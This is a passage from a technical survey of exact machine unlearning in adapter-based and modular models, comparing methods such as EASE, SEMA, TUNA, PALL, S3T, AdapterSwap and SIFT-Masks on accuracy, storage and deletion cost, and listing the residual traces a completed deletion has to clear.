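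The prompts in L2P's pool also keep training during later tasks, which Zhou and colleagues blame for continued forgetting. In their 20-task test on CIFAR-100, L2P reached 79.9%, slightly below the class averages.

### EASE: a new adapter for every task

Zhou and colleagues' own method, EASE, adds a set of small modules to the encoder's layers for each task and trains them only on that task's data. After ten tasks, EASE runs the encoder ten times on each image, once with each set, and compares the ten different encodings with stored class averages.

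Let $\phi(x; A_i)$ be the encoding of input $x$ with adapter $i$, and $p_{c,i}$ the average encoding of class $c$ with that adapter. If class $c$ belongs to task $b$, its score is

$$p_{c,b}^\top \phi(x; A_b) + 0.1 \sum_{i \neq b} p_{c,i}^\top \phi(x; A_i),$$

apart from a scaling of the vectors to equal length. The adapter trained on the class's own task gets ten times the weight of any other.

EASE can't compute some of these averages, because the images from the first task are gone when the second task arrives and can't be passed through the second adapter. It estimates the missing averages from similar classes instead. If the first adapter's outputs for cats are closer to its outputs for lions than to those for buses, the estimated average for cats with the second adapter will also be closer to the average for lions.

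### SEMA: new adapters only when the data change

EASE grows with every task, even if the new task resembles an old one. *Self-Expansion of Pre-trained Models with Mixture of Adapters for Continual Learning* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SEMA to avoid this. Each adapter in SEMA has an autoencoder that learns what the adapter's inputs look like. When a new task arrives, SEMA goes layer by layer and adds an adapter only if every autoencoder in that layer has an unusually high reconstruction error on the new data. Otherwise, it reuses the layer's existing adapters.

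In SEMA, a small trainable router in each layer weights every adapter's output and sums the results, so each image needs only one encoder pass. When SEMA adds an adapter, it trains that adapter and the new part of the router, and freezes everything older.

This protects old classes less than it seems to. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* that SEMA sends images from early tasks to adapters added later. The router's weights must add up to 1, so a new adapter takes weight from the old ones. For example, if two adapters have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for an image, and a new adapter gets the same raw score as the first, the weights become 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41. The image then passes partly through an adapter that was never trained on its class.

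Guo and colleagues add one penalty that keeps the routing of old classes close to what it was, and another that stops a few adapters from handling most of the new data. Final accuracy was 93.8% on VTAB, a benchmark with five visually distinct kinds of image, versus 88.1% for SEMA. On ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, it was 79.4% versus 78.0%. The first penalty uses the stored mean and variance of the router's inputs for each old class, so deleting training data would require updating those too.

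### TUNA: one selected adapter and one fused adapter

*Integrating Task-Specific and Universal Adapters for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (Wang, Zhou and Ye, 2025) introduces TUNA, which also trains an adapter for each task. The loss penalizes overlap between the new adapter's weights and those of earlier adapters, so that the new adapter learns different features.

To classify an image, TUNA makes a prediction with every adapter and selects the most confident one. Confidence here means low entropy,

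$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the adapter gives to class $c$. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.09, so TUNA prefers the adapter that gave the first prediction. In a preliminary test on two datasets, Wang, Zhou and Ye found that lower entropy went with higher accuracy.

A confident adapter can still be wrong about classes it didn't learn to tell apart. In one example from the paper, a task's adapter misclassifies a golden retriever as a lion. TUNA therefore adds the prediction of a fused adapter, which it builds from all the others one weight at a time. For each weight, TUNA sums the adapters' values to decide the sign, then uses the value with that sign that is largest in magnitude. For example, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 add up to 0.1, which is positive, so the fused weight is 0.3.

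The fused adapter alone is a poor substitute for the full TUNA system. *Dynamical Adapter Fusion* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested it alone and reported 72.9% on ImageNet-R and 28.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. TUNA's own paper reports 79.4% and 64.8% for the full system, but with ten tasks that system needs eleven encoder passes per image.

### One adapter against many

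Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapter, One Pass*, tested whether all these adapters are necessary. They used the same frozen base-size vision transformer for every method, with adapters of the same size in the same layers, and repeated each test with ten random class orders. Their own system trains a single adapter on all the tasks in turn and classifies with a version of ridge regression that gives rare classes more weight.

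A ridge head needs only the sums $S$ and $G$ over the training encodings, so it can learn new classes without the old data. But if the adapter keeps training, the old sums describe encodings that the model no longer produces. Dopico-Castro and colleagues call this classifier obsolescence and correct it in two ways. A penalty during training keeps the encodings from moving far. After each task, the system also fits a matrix $P$ that converts the current task's old encodings into its new ones, and applies it to the stored sums:

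$$S \leftarrow P^\top S P, \qquad G \leftarrow P^\top G.$$

The table gives final accuracy over all classes, and the energy used to classify 1,000 images from ImageNet-R.

| Method | Encoder passes | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | VTAB, 5 tasks | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 1 | 65.3% | 86.2% | 92.8% | not given |
| One adapter, frozen after the first task | 1 | 79.3% | 90.2% | 93.7% | not given |
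| EASE | one per task | 75.4% | 85.0% | 92.3% | 4,754 J |
| SEMA | 1 | 73.1% | 82.8% | 87.5% | 479 J |
| TUNA | one per task, plus one | 78.9% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 5,252 J |
| One adapter, trained on every task | 1 | 80.4% | 91.0% | 94.2% | 456 J |

The single adapter that trains on every task is the most accurate on all three benchmarks and uses about an eleventh of TUNA's energy. An adapter trained only on the first task and then frozen comes within 1.1 points of it on each benchmark. The frozen adapter beats EASE and SEMA on all three benchmarks and TUNA on two.

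On CIFAR-100 and VTAB, even the encoder with no adapter beats EASE and SEMA, and its classifier probably accounts for much of the difference. The no-adapter system apparently uses the same form of ridge regression as the single-adapter system, while EASE uses class averages. On CIFAR-100, class averages without an adapter scored 81.3% in Zhou and colleagues' test, so replacing them with ridge regression gains about as much as adding EASE's 20 adapters. Adapters matter much more on ImageNet-R, whose drawings and sculptures look less like the pretraining photographs.

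SEMA's result may also depend on the encoder. SEMA scored about 5 points higher on ImageNet-R in Guo and colleagues' test, which used an encoder trained further on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Liu, Diao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. After each task, they blend the new adapter with the previous blend and with the average of all earlier adapters, and keep only the result. This single adapter scored 91.2% on CIFAR-100 and 79.6% on ImageNet-R. TUNA's own figures are 90.7% and 79.4%, but both papers used only one class order, so these differences are too small to show which method is better. TUNA scored 2.2 points higher on ImageNet-A.

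A side experiment in the same paper measures how much an adapter gains from earlier tasks. On ImageNet-R, the last task's adapter alone reached a final accuracy of 74.0% when its training started from random weights and 77.9% when it started from the average of the earlier adapters. Exact deletion with isolated adapters rules out starting from that average, so isolation lowered accuracy by about 4 points here.

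### When separate adapters help

Dopico-Castro and colleagues used VTAB to test when isolation helps. VTAB has five domains of ten classes each, so it divides naturally into one task and one adapter per domain. They then mixed more and more domains into each task, keeping the number of tasks and classes the same. EASE lost 8.6 points as the mixing increased, while the single adapter lost 0.6 and TUNA lost 1.1.

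They also built an idealised system that had one adapter per domain and was told the domain of every image. It lost 13.4 points of accuracy when each domain appeared in several tasks, because training a domain's adapter again made the statistics stored for its earlier classes obsolete. Correcting those statistics restored the accuracy, so the adapters' encodings were still good. The researchers conclude that isolating tasks in separate adapters helps only when the tasks are clearly distinct, and that a system should add an adapter only when the existing one can't learn any more.

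This obsolescence is mostly a problem for systems that discard their training data. A developer who keeps the data to handle deletions can refit the classifier whenever an adapter changes. LegoNet doesn't have the problem because its encoder never changes.

The energy comparison doesn't apply to LegoNet either, because EASE and TUNA need many encoder passes for adapters that sit inside the encoder's layers, while any number of heads can share one pass. These studies also didn't test adapters trained on overlapping parts of a single dataset, where averaging produced clear gains in LegoNet's ablations. The results do weaken the general case for multiple adapters, because a good single-adapter baseline matched or beat the more complicated systems.

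### What a deletion would require

A continually trained adapter learns every task in the same set of weights, so a deleted record may have influenced all the weights. If the developer saved a checkpoint after each task, they can retrain from the last checkpoint before the task that contained the record, as SISA does with its slices.

EASE comes closest to the isolation that exact deletion needs. Each adapter trains on one task's data with a temporary head, which EASE then discards, so a record doesn't influence any other task's adapter, but it does influence the class averages. After retraining the adapter, the developer has to pass the later tasks' data through it again to recompute their averages, and then redo the averages that EASE estimates.

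SEMA's adapters partly depend on one another, so a record from the first task can influence all later training. Earlier records shape the autoencoders that determine whether a later task gets a new adapter, and in which layer. The new adapter then trains while the old ones contribute to the same output.

The same is true of TUNA. The penalty on overlapping weights makes each adapter's training depend on all earlier adapters. The shared head also trains on stored statistics of old classes, and the fused adapter combines the weights of all the others. Dopico-Castro and colleagues describe TUNA's adapters as snapshots of a single adapter trained on all the tasks, while the TUNA paper describes a newly initialised adapter for each task. In either case, deleting data from an early task affects the later adapters.

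The next table estimates how much adapter training a developer would have to repeat after a deletion. It assumes that there are ten tasks of equal size, that the deleted data is equally likely to come from any of them, and that the developer saved checkpoints and still has the remaining data. For SEMA, it also assumes that every task adds adapters.

| Design | Adapters that a record can influence | Average share of adapter training to repeat | ImageNet-R accuracy |
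|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, frozen after the first task | the adapter, if the record is in the first task | 1% | 79.3% |
| EASE | its own task's | 10% | 75.4% |
| SEMA | its own task's and all later ones | 55% | 73.1% |
| TUNA | its own task's and all later ones | 55% | 78.9% |
| One adapter, trained on every task | the only one | 55% | 80.4% |

If each record influences every later task, deleting one means repeating its own task and all the later ones, which averages 5.5 tasks when deletions are spread evenly across ten. If the adapter is frozen after the first task, nine in ten deletions need no adapter training, because the developer can subtract the record from the ridge head's sums. Deleting a record from the first task still requires retraining the adapter on that task and re-encoding all the data.

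The frozen adapter is the most attractive of these designs for deletion. It loses 1.1 points on ImageNet-R but avoids nearly all the retraining. A developer could eliminate the remaining 1% of retraining by training the adapter on data that nobody can withdraw and using deletable data only for the ridge head. Huang and colleagues' Analytic Continual Unlearning has the same structure. An adapter trained this way would probably add less than the 14 points gained on ImageNet-R, where the first task came from the same dataset as the rest.

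### Deleting a whole task

Some continual-learning systems handle deletion requests, but only for whole tasks. Liu, Liu and Stone let the user instruct the system, for each task, to learn it permanently, learn it temporarily, or forget it if it was learned earlier. One of their examples is a household robot that learns to help with a medical treatment and later has to forget how, so that a visiting friend sees no sign of the treatment.

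One continual learning system trains a separate network for each temporary task and deletes that network on request. The deletion is exact because no other network learned from the task's data. Making the model perform badly on the forgotten task would be less private, because if related tasks should have given the model some skill at it, random answers would reveal that someone had the task removed.

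A person's right to erasure doesn't depend on whether the developer called a task permanent, so every task that uses personal data would have to be temporary. The system would then need a complete network for each one. In *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025) try to save that space with PALL, a method that fits all the tasks into one network.

1. For each new task, select a small share of the network's weights, such as a tenth if there are ten tasks. The selection may include frozen weights from earlier tasks.
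2. Train only the selected weights that no earlier task has used, then freeze them. Reset all unused weights to random values.
3. Store a few of the task's examples, together with the model's scores for them.
4. To delete a task, reset the weights trained on it to random values and discard its stored examples.
5. If later tasks had borrowed any of those weights, retrain the borrowed weights briefly on those tasks' stored examples.

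The results are averages over 20 runs, each with three tasks deleted. The table compares PALL with a separate network for each task. The sizes are for a model that has learned every task and deleted none.

| Dataset | Accuracy, PALL | Accuracy, separate networks | Size, PALL | Size, separate networks | Accuracy lost per deletion, PALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 94.34% | 95.19% | 49 MB | 213 MB | 0.60 points |
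| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 72.35% | 73.22% | 107 MB | 813 MB | 0.40 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | 62.14% | 61.69% | 34 MB | 413 MB | 0.64 points |

PALL is nearly as accurate as separate networks and four to twelve times smaller. These accuracies aren't comparable with the earlier ones in this section, because PALL is given each image's task and chooses only among that task's classes.

Özdenizci and colleagues describe the deletion as exact because no remaining weight was trained on the deleted task's data. But their formal definition, like the one used here, requires the resulting model to have the same distribution as one trained without that task, and PALL doesn't achieve this when tasks share weights. Suppose the second task reuses weights from the first. Training then adjusts its own weights to work with the shared ones. Deleting the first task resets the shared weights, but the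 second task's own weights still depend on their old values. Step 5 also trains the shared weights to reproduce the stored scores, which came from the model before the deletion.

This problem goes away without sharing. The researchers tested a version that gives each task its own randomly chosen part of the network. With 100 tasks on Tiny-ImageNet, it scored 80.7%, compared with 86.1% for PALL and 86.8% for separate networks.

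Separate adapters on a frozen encoder are small, so there is little reason to accept either the shared weights or the lower accuracy. EASE adds only 14.6 MB to the encoder for all ten tasks of ImageNet-R.

Deletion by task also works only if requests cover whole tasks. To remove one person's photo from a task that contains thousands of people's photos, PALL would have to delete the whole task and learn it again from the remaining data. PALL suits a system in which each task belongs to a single customer, who may eventually ask to have all their data deleted.

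## Handling a stream of requests, including in language models

A deployed system keeps receiving deletion requests, often while it is answering other users. Retraining takes time, so the developer has to decide what the system should do in the meantime.

### Retrain, wait or switch off

The simplest way to handle a deletion request is to retrain the affected adapters immediately. With a ridge head, this takes a fraction of a second and leaves little else to decide. Retraining adapters inside a large model can take hours. In the meantime, the old adapters either stay in use, still influenced by the deleted record, or are taken offline.

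Batching the requests reduces retraining but makes people wait longer. Alternatively, the developer can switch off the affected adapters immediately, which ends the record's influence, and retrain them later, perhaps overnight. Until then, the system lacks everything else those adapters learned.

Switching off a SISA sub-model leaves no weight that depends on the deleted record. But the result has the distribution of a model trained without the whole shard, and the definition of exact unlearning used so far calls for a model trained without only that record. Abdullah X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale* that "the model trained without" certain data is ambiguous until somebody specifies the training run. A developer who switches adapters off and calls the deletion exact should therefore state which model the result matches.

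LegoNet is poorly suited to this approach because new inputs that resemble the deleted record lose all their nearest adapters at once and must use more distant ones. With $k = 10$, ten scattered requests would switch off about two thirds of the adapters in a system with 100, but only about a tenth in a system with 1,000.

Dukler and colleagues tested how much accuracy a system loses when it drops data without retraining. They started with 256 shards and removed a whole shard at each request, along with every adapter that had used it. Averaged over their seven datasets, SAFE lost a smaller share of its accuracy than random shards did, with or without class averages. In all three systems, each removal reduced accuracy more than the one before. A developer can therefore postpone retraining after the first few requests with little loss of accuracy, but not indefinitely.

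### What changes over many requests

With approximate methods, errors can also carry over from one request to the next, because each deletion starts from the model the previous one produced. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains that a guarantee for a single deletion is therefore not enough for a long series. The order of the requests can matter too, and *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) studies how to order a batch of pending deletions.

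Neither problem arises in SISA or LegoNet, because every retraining starts from clean weights, whatever order the requests came in.

The exactness proof assumes that people don't choose what to delete by looking at the published models, and a stream of requests makes this condition harder to satisfy. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a requester who sees the updated model after every deletion and uses it to pick the next record. Even someone who deletes one photo, studies the new model and then deletes another fits that description. Keeping the individual adapters private and publishing only their combined predictions reveals less, but the proof still doesn't apply.

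### S3T: one layer at a time

The choice between retraining a sub-model and switching it off matters more in large language models, because retraining even one sub-model takes a lot of compute. In these systems, the frozen part is usually called the base model, and the adapters are usually LoRA modules inside its layers.

Without separate modules, exact deletion requires repeating the training run. X did this by logging every step, including the random seeds, and replaying the run from the last checkpoint before the deleted data appeared. The replay of a model with 2.8 billion parameters matched a reference run bit for bit. But if a run uses each record once, deleting one random record requires replaying half the run on average, and deleting ten requires replaying about 91%.

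*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S3T (sequence-aware sharded sliced training), which can handle many deletion requests before any retraining. S3T builds on SISA's slices but gives each slice its own layers.

1. Divide the data into shards and train a separate set of LoRA modules for each shard. Divide each shard into slices.
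2. Train the LoRA modules in the top layers of the model on slice 1, with all other LoRA modules switched off.
3. Freeze those modules, and train the ones in the next layers down on slices 1 and 2 together.
4. Continue downwards, adding one slice each time, until the lowest group of layers has trained on the whole shard.
5. To delete a record from slice 3, set the third group of modules and all later groups to zero.

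Step 5 restores the model exactly as it was before slice 3 entered training, because the earlier modules haven't changed since. To do the same, SISA needs a stored checkpoint for every slice, while S3T stores only one set of modules.

The researchers chose the training direction and the growing sets of data by experiment. Training from the bottom layers up didn't converge, and training each group on only its own slice of the data converged less well.

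S3T assumes that deletion requests concern only the fine-tuning data. If a deleted document was also in the base model's pretraining data, it still influences the base model.

### Four slices in four orders

A deletion from slice 1 switches off every module in the shard. S3T therefore trains several sets of modules per shard, each with the slices in a different order, and uses the set that has the most slices left.

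Suppose a shard has four slices and the developer trains one set of adapters on each of four slice orders, which are rotations of one another. A request to delete a record in slice 1 arrives, followed by one for a record in slice 2. The table lists the slices that each set can still use.

| Training order | After a deletion from slice 1 | After a deletion from slice 2 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none |
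| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none |

After the first deletion request, the system uses the last set, which still has three slices. After the second, it uses the third set, which has two slices. If the system had used only the first order, the shard would have had no fine-tuned model after the first request.

The rotations don't cover every case. If the second request had been for slice 3, slices 2 and 4 would be intact, but no order begins with those two, so the best remaining set would have one slice. Training all 24 possible orders would cover this case. For two random requests to the same shard, the chance that a set with at least two slices remains is 75% with the four rotations and 25% with a single order.

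If some slices are more likely to receive deletion requests, such as those with data from younger users, the developer can choose orders that put those slices late. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give an algorithm that does this while keeping the orders as different from one another as possible.

### How many requests S3T can absorb

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define a system's deletion rate as the expected number of requests until it has to be retrained from scratch. Let $m$ be the number of shards (written $s$ earlier), $L$ the number of slices per shard, and $B$ the number of orders trained per shard. They prove that the deletion rate is

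$$O\big(mL \log(m \min(B, L))\big) \text{ for S3T} \qquad \text{and} \qquad O(mL \log m) \text{ for SISA,}$$

where $\min(B, L)$ is the smaller of the two numbers and $O$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors and smaller terms.

The proof treats the requests like a collector trying to complete a set of cards. A set of modules becomes useless when a request hits the first slice in its order. With well-chosen orders, each shard has $\min(B, L)$ different first slices, so the whole system fails once requests have hit all $m \min(B, L)$ of them. When $j$ of these are still untouched, a random request hits one with probability $j/(mL)$, which takes $mL/j$ requests on average. Adding up these waiting times gives

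$$mL\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m\min(B, L)}\right),$$

and the sum in brackets grows like a logarithm. SISA has one order per shard, so its sum stops at $1/m$. Training more than $L$ orders doesn't raise the deletion rate, because every slice already comes first in some order, but it does make it likelier that a good set remains.

The formula agrees well with an experiment on a vision transformer with five shards and six slices per shard.

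| Orders per shard | Storage for the modules | Deletion rate, measured | Deletion rate, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 GB | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| 2 | 0.42 GB | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| 3 | 0.63 GB | 100.8 | 99.5 |
| 4 | 0.84 GB | 107.8 | 107.9 |
| 5 | 1.05 GB | 110.1 | 114.5 |
| 6 | 1.26 GB | 124.1 | 119.8 |

The deletion rate overstates how long such a system stays useful, because it counts requests until no shard has a working model. This system has 30 slices. After 30 random requests, only about 36% of the slices are untouched, and after 66, only about 11%. Most developers would want to retrain well before the last shard loses its model.

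The result also assumes that requests are spread evenly. One person who withdraws 100 photos scattered across the slices could disable most of the system in a day, unless the developer groups records by owner.

### Accuracy, deletion time and extra training

Training one group of layers at a time did little harm to accuracy. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models to follow instructions, using four slices for each. The figures average eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning for the Llama 2 models, and seven of those eight for Llama 3.

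| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | S3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 58.7% | 61.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 61.4% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 62.5% | 63.6% | 64.1% |

S3T comes within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning on all three. However, fine-tuning adds only 1 to 2.4 points here, so even a poor method was unlikely to fall far behind. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that switching off slices barely lowered most of these scores. Some text classification tasks with RoBERTa, a smaller model, are a harder test, and accuracy on them dropped considerably as slices were switched off.

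The number of layers limits the number of slices. The 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, and the researchers gave each slice ten of them. When they tried one layer per slice on a text task with RoBERTa, accuracy was poor.

On CIFAR-10, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T in total to handle 1,000 deletion requests, and full retraining after every request took 25 times as long as S3T. Both SISA and S3T kept using their remaining models and retrained only when none were left. The totals include retraining and swapping models, but apparently not the training before deployment, where S3T does its extra work.

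To count that work, suppose that training time is proportional to the number of records times the number of layers being trained, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do. With $N$ records and $\ell$ layers, ordinary fine-tuning takes $N\ell$ units per epoch. One S3T order takes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{iN}{L} \cdot \frac{\ell}{L} = \frac{L+1}{2L}\, N\ell.$$

With four slices, this takes 0.625 times as long as an ordinary fine-tuning run, so four orders take 2.5 times as long. With six slices and six orders, the factor is 3.5.

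These figures are probably too low, because every stage must also run its data through the layers it isn't training. If each stage lasts as many epochs as ordinary fine-tuning, and a full backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, four orders take nearly nine times as much arithmetic as ordinary fine-tuning.

The extra orders keep the system accurate and available between retrainings, but they don't save computation overall. In the experiment with six slices, going from one order to six raised the deletion rate 1.9-fold but required six times as much training, which the developer has to repeat after each complete failure. A developer who can easily retrain in the background may need only one or two orders.

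### AdapterSwap: one module per group of documents

S3T splits data at random, but many organisations already divide their documents by department or source. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman and Van Durme) trains one LoRA module for each such group on a frozen language model. A retriever picks the module whose group most resembles the query. Deleting a document requires retraining only its group's module, which took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on all the data.

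The test used about a million web pages from 21 sites, with one module per site. The model received the first half of a page, and its perplexity was measured on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so a value near 1 means the model has almost memorised the text. The last column comes from a separate test in which the retriever had to use another site's module.

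| Base model | Module trained on the page | Module retrained without the page | Site's module blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 2.9 | 13.4 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8 | 11.9 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.4 | 15.4 | 28.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.7 | 25.8 | 68.0 |

The first column shows how closely a module can memorise its data, which is why deletion matters. Blocking a module has the same effect as switching it off after a deletion request. The last two columns give a rough idea of what retraining recovers, because a module trained on a site's other pages predicts an unseen page from that site better than a module trained on data from elsewhere.

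Fleshman and Van Durme designed the blocking for access control, so that a hospital's finance staff, for instance, can't use a module trained on patient records. The same mechanism can therefore serve both access control and deletion requests.

Combining modules worked badly. The retriever ranked the right module first 69% to 81% of the time and in the top three at least 93% of the time, but averaging the top three raised Gemma's perplexity from 3.1 to 1,456. LegoNet avoids this problem because it averages its heads' predictions, whereas AdapterSwap combines the weights of modules inside the network.

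A deletion request can also affect the retriever, which Fleshman and Van Durme fit on sample documents held out from each group. If someone withdraws one of those samples, the retriever needs retraining, but no module does. This takes little time because the retriever is small.

AdapterSwap's guarantee covers only the modules. The test pages came from a public web crawl, and the base models' pretraining data may well have included some of them. Retraining a module can't remove what the base model learned from a page.

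Switching a module off also matters because an active module can leak its data. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model to which data owners contribute separately trained modules. The researchers extracted 0.7% of 10,000 mathematical documents in a test with the mathematics module included. They recommend training with differential privacy if the data are sensitive.

### SIFT-Masks: subtracting a user from a merged model

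A service with thousands of users may not want to store a module for each. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the model separately for each user and store only the sum of the weight changes. To delete a user, they repeat that user's fine-tuning, which reproduces the same changes, and subtract them from the sum. The sum is then the same as if the user had never been included.

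The arithmetic resembles the ridge head's, but adding up hundreds of fine-tuned networks usually gives a poor model. One user's increase to a weight can cancel another's decrease. In a test with 200 fictional authors, the merged model answered questions about them no better than the original model did.

Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, reduces this interference.

1. Before any training, choose a random sign, plus or minus, for every weight.
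2. While fine-tuning for a user, allow each weight to change only in the direction of its sign. Reset any other change to zero.
3. Record which weights changed. This is the user's mask, and it takes one bit per weight.
4. Average all users' changes, which gives the same result as the total up to a scaling factor.
5. To serve a user, apply only the part of the average that the user's mask selects.

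Suppose the signs for three weights are plus, minus and plus. Anna's fine-tuning changes them by 0.4, 0 and 0.2, and Ben's by 0, −0.6 and 0.4. The averages are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.3. Anna's mask selects the first and third weights, so the change of −0.3, which comes only from Ben's fine-tuning, doesn't affect her model. If Ben leaves, the averages become 0.4, 0 and 0.2, and Anna's mask stays the same.

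Earlier masking methods computed each mask by comparing a user's changes with the merged model. Removing one user then altered everyone's mask, so the developer had to fine-tune again for all the remaining users. SIFT-Masks avoids this because the random signs don't depend on anyone's data. Deleting 500 users one by one requires about 500 small fine-tuning runs, while retraining a shared model after each request requires processing users' data about 125,000 times.

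The largest test used comments from Reddit, divided into 2,500 tasks, with LoRA modules on a model of 700 million parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Storage | Work to delete one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate module for each task | 86% | 95 GB | delete a file |
| SIFT-Masks | 82% | 3 GB | retrain one module and subtract it |
| One module trained on all the data | 74% | 38 MB | retrain on all remaining data |
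| Plain merging | 59% | 38 MB | retrain one module and subtract it |

SIFT-Masks beats a single shared module by 8 points, probably because similar comments can appear in different forums and it helps to know who is writing. But separate modules are even more accurate, and the 95 GB they take up is not much for a service with 2,500 users. Merging is more useful when the modules are large. Without LoRA, separate models for the same tasks would take up about 7 TB.

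Subtraction also depends on reproducing the original fine-tuning exactly. The developer must keep each user's data, the software and the hardware unchanged until the deletion, or part of the user's influence will remain in the total. Kuo and colleagues state that their method can't remove anything from the pretrained model, because they didn't train that model this way.

### A deletable module for each user

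If storage isn't a problem, the developer can keep each user's data out of the shared weights. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system with three layers: a frozen language model, four shared LoRA modules for subjects such as security and programming, and a small folder for each user.

The folder takes up 2 to 5 MB and holds a list of numbers, a set of steering vectors and a small personal LoRA module. The list of numbers makes the system favour the subjects the user asks about most. The system adds the steering vectors to the outputs of certain layers to change the style of its answers, for example to make them more formal. The LoRA module trains on pairs of answers, one the user would like and one they would dislike, while all the shared weights stay frozen.

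To delete a user, the operator deletes that user's folder. This requires no retraining and doesn't change anyone else's answers. The deletion is exact because no other weight depended on the user's data. The system can handle any number of requests in any order.

The researchers tested the method on two language models, with 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. They compared answers generated without the user's folder with stored answers from the unpersonalised system, and counted the deletion as verified if the word frequencies were close enough. Between 82% and 89% of cases passed. Both sets of answers came from the same weights, so the failures were due to random variation, not remaining user data. A looser threshold raised the pass rate to 97% or more.

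The evidence that the folders are useful is weaker. All four users were synthetic, each with a different subject, and the researchers measured style by counting keywords. They didn't test which of a folder's three parts matters, or whether real people would prefer the personalised answers.

Storing all of a user's data in one folder also makes the data easier to steal. Someone who copied the folder could load it into their own copy of the same open model, so Schneider and colleagues call for encryption and access controls. The operator must also delete back-ups of the folder and the conversations used to create it.

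In this design, nothing the system learns from one user improves its answers to another. The researchers suggest updating the shared modules from user data with differential privacy, but that would put some of the users' influence back into weights that nobody can simply delete. As in the other designs, the base model also keeps what it learned in pretraining, so if that data included a user's public posts, deleting the user's folder doesn't remove their influence.

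## Checking that a deletion is complete

Deleting a folder or retraining an adapter removes a record from that module only. The record may also have influenced a key, a cached file or the choice of learning rate, and ordinary deletion doesn't change any of these.

A developer can find many such traces by training the system twice with the same random seeds, once with a test record and once without it, and comparing every file that the two runs produce. In LegoNet, only the record's $k$ adapters, their lists and the cache should differ. For this to work, the software has to tie its random choices to record identifiers, because otherwise removing one entry from a list shifts every later draw. It also helps to test records in unusual roles, such as the source of a key or a validation image that decides between two settings, because a system can pass the test for an ordinary record and fail it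 for one of those.

### What may still depend on the record

| What may remain | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A key made from the record | Look up the source of each key | Redraw the key and retrain every adapter whose list changes |
| Clusters or a shard graph | Repeat the grouping without the record | Retrain every part whose members change |
| Cached encodings | Search by record identifier, including altered copies | Delete every entry |
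| Old checkpoints and back-ups | Compare the data list of each file with the identifier | Delete every file made after the record entered training |
| Stored sums | Add up the remaining encodings again | Replace the sums, which also clears any numerical drift |
| Normalisation statistics | Compare the encoder's running averages with the original download | Restore the original, encode everything again and retrain all adapters |
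| Settings such as $n$, $k$ and the learning rate | Repeat the selection without the record | If the winner changes, retrain with the new one |
| Labels that the model gave to other data | Label those data again with the updated model | Retrain on the changed labels |
| The encoder | Search its pretraining data for the record | Replace the encoder, or exclude pretraining from the promise |

Developers often rescale encodings by the mean and variance of the training set before fitting a head. Removing one record changes the mean and variance, which slightly changes every rescaled encoding and therefore every adapter. Computing the mean and variance from external images avoids this.

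Duplicates are easy to miss because a second upload of the same photo has its own identifier. Comparing the stored encodings helps find them, since a near-copy will have an encoding very close to the deleted one. A person should look at the matches before deleting them, because a similar photo may belong to somebody else.

Repeating a selection or relabelling a large dataset after each request sounds slow, but for ridge heads Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a way to skip most of the work. If a deletion changes the head's weights by $\Delta W$, the gap between two class scores for an encoding $f$ changes by at most

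$$\sqrt{2}\,\lVert f \rVert\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta W$ can stretch a vector. For an encoding of length 20 and a change of 0.001, the bound is 0.028, so an image whose top class leads by 0.1 keeps its label. The system rechecks only the images with smaller leads. The result matched a complete rerun, up to rounding, in all 2,400 requests they tried. For deletions of unlabelled images, it took 20 milliseconds, compared with 177 for rechecking every image.

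### LegoNet's keys

LegoNet's keys are harder to deal with because each is a noisy copy of a training image's encoding and remains after that image is deleted. Yu and colleagues call the noise "slight" and give no privacy guarantee for it.

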